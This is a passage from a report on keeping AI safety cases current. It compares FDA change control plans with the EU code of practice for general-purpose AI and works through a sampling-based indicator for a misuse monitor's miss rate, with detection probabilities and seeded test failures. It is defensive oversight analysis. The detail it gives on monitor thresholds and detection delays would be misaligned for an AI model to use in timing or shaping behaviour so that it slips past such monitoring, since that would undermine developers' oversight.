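Some changes happen too often for the developer to reassess the whole safety case each time. In the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues, for example, the developer retrains its classifiers every 24 hours. The developer also promises to act within a month if risk rises too far.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with a similar problem in medical software that learns from data. Companies normally need new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

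In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and wants to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. The plan might require each new version to find at least 95% of bleeds on every make of scanner, with no more false alarms than before. The company can release a new version to hospitals if it passes, and otherwise keeps the old one. Using the software to look for tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

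This approach would suit a monitor well. Before seeing the results, the developer could agree on a range of thresholds, the required coverage for each type of failure and a maximum false alarm rate. It then could not quietly relax these limits when a new version does badly. But it should refresh the test data regularly, or a version may eventually pass by luck, as in the example with 20 monitors.

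The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, covering the risks and the reasons for accepting them. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. The code's examples include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the original tests were less valid than they seemed. A developer that makes the change itself must finish the update before releasing the changed model. Developers must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

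| | FDA change control plan | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | Changes that the company plans | Anything that materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk |
| Who judges the tests before the change | The FDA, when it approves the plan | The developer |
| What happens after an unexpected event | The plan does not deal with it, although other FDA rules cover injuries and malfunctions | The developer reassesses the risk and updates the report |
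| Main weakness | The world can change in ways the plan did not foresee | The developer is the first to decide what counts as material |

The EU code covers more of the events that should reopen a case than an FDA-style change plan does, but its materiality test leaves more to judgement. A developer might raise a threshold slightly ten times and decide each time that the change is not material. Under the change plan, those increases would eventually reach a limit the developer had agreed to beforehand. A developer could combine the two, using a change plan for routine retraining and the EU's broader list for everything else.

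### An indicator for a monitor

The developer still has to notice when a claim has stopped being true, and incidents alone are a poor way to find out. UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators for this purpose. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim in the safety case, with a limit on the values consistent with that claim. If the measurement crosses the limit, that is evidence that the claim may be false. A general performance figure, such as the number of prompts a monitor checks each day, can't provide such evidence because no claim depends on it.

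Suppose a safety case claims that a monitor misses at most 10 failures per million exchanges. Each month, reviewers read a random sample of 30,000 exchanges that the monitor passed. If the claim is true, they should find at most 0.3 missed failures on average. The developer sets the limit at two. Even if the true rate is exactly 10 per million, reviewers will find two or more in only about 4% of months, so reaching the limit is a good reason to reopen the claim.

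If the true rate rises to 100 per million, the reviewers have about an 80% chance of finding at least two in the first month. If it rises only to 43, as in the example with 300 extra genuine alarms, the chance is about 37%, and the developer would wait nearly three months on average for a breach of the limit. The developer can shorten the wait by reading more exchanges, which takes more staff time, or by lowering the limit to one, which would produce a false warning in about a quarter of months.

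The indicator's accuracy also depends on how many failures the reviewers catch. If they miss half of the failures in their sample, the true rate could be twice as high as it appears. The developer can check how many they miss by adding some known failures to the sample without telling them.
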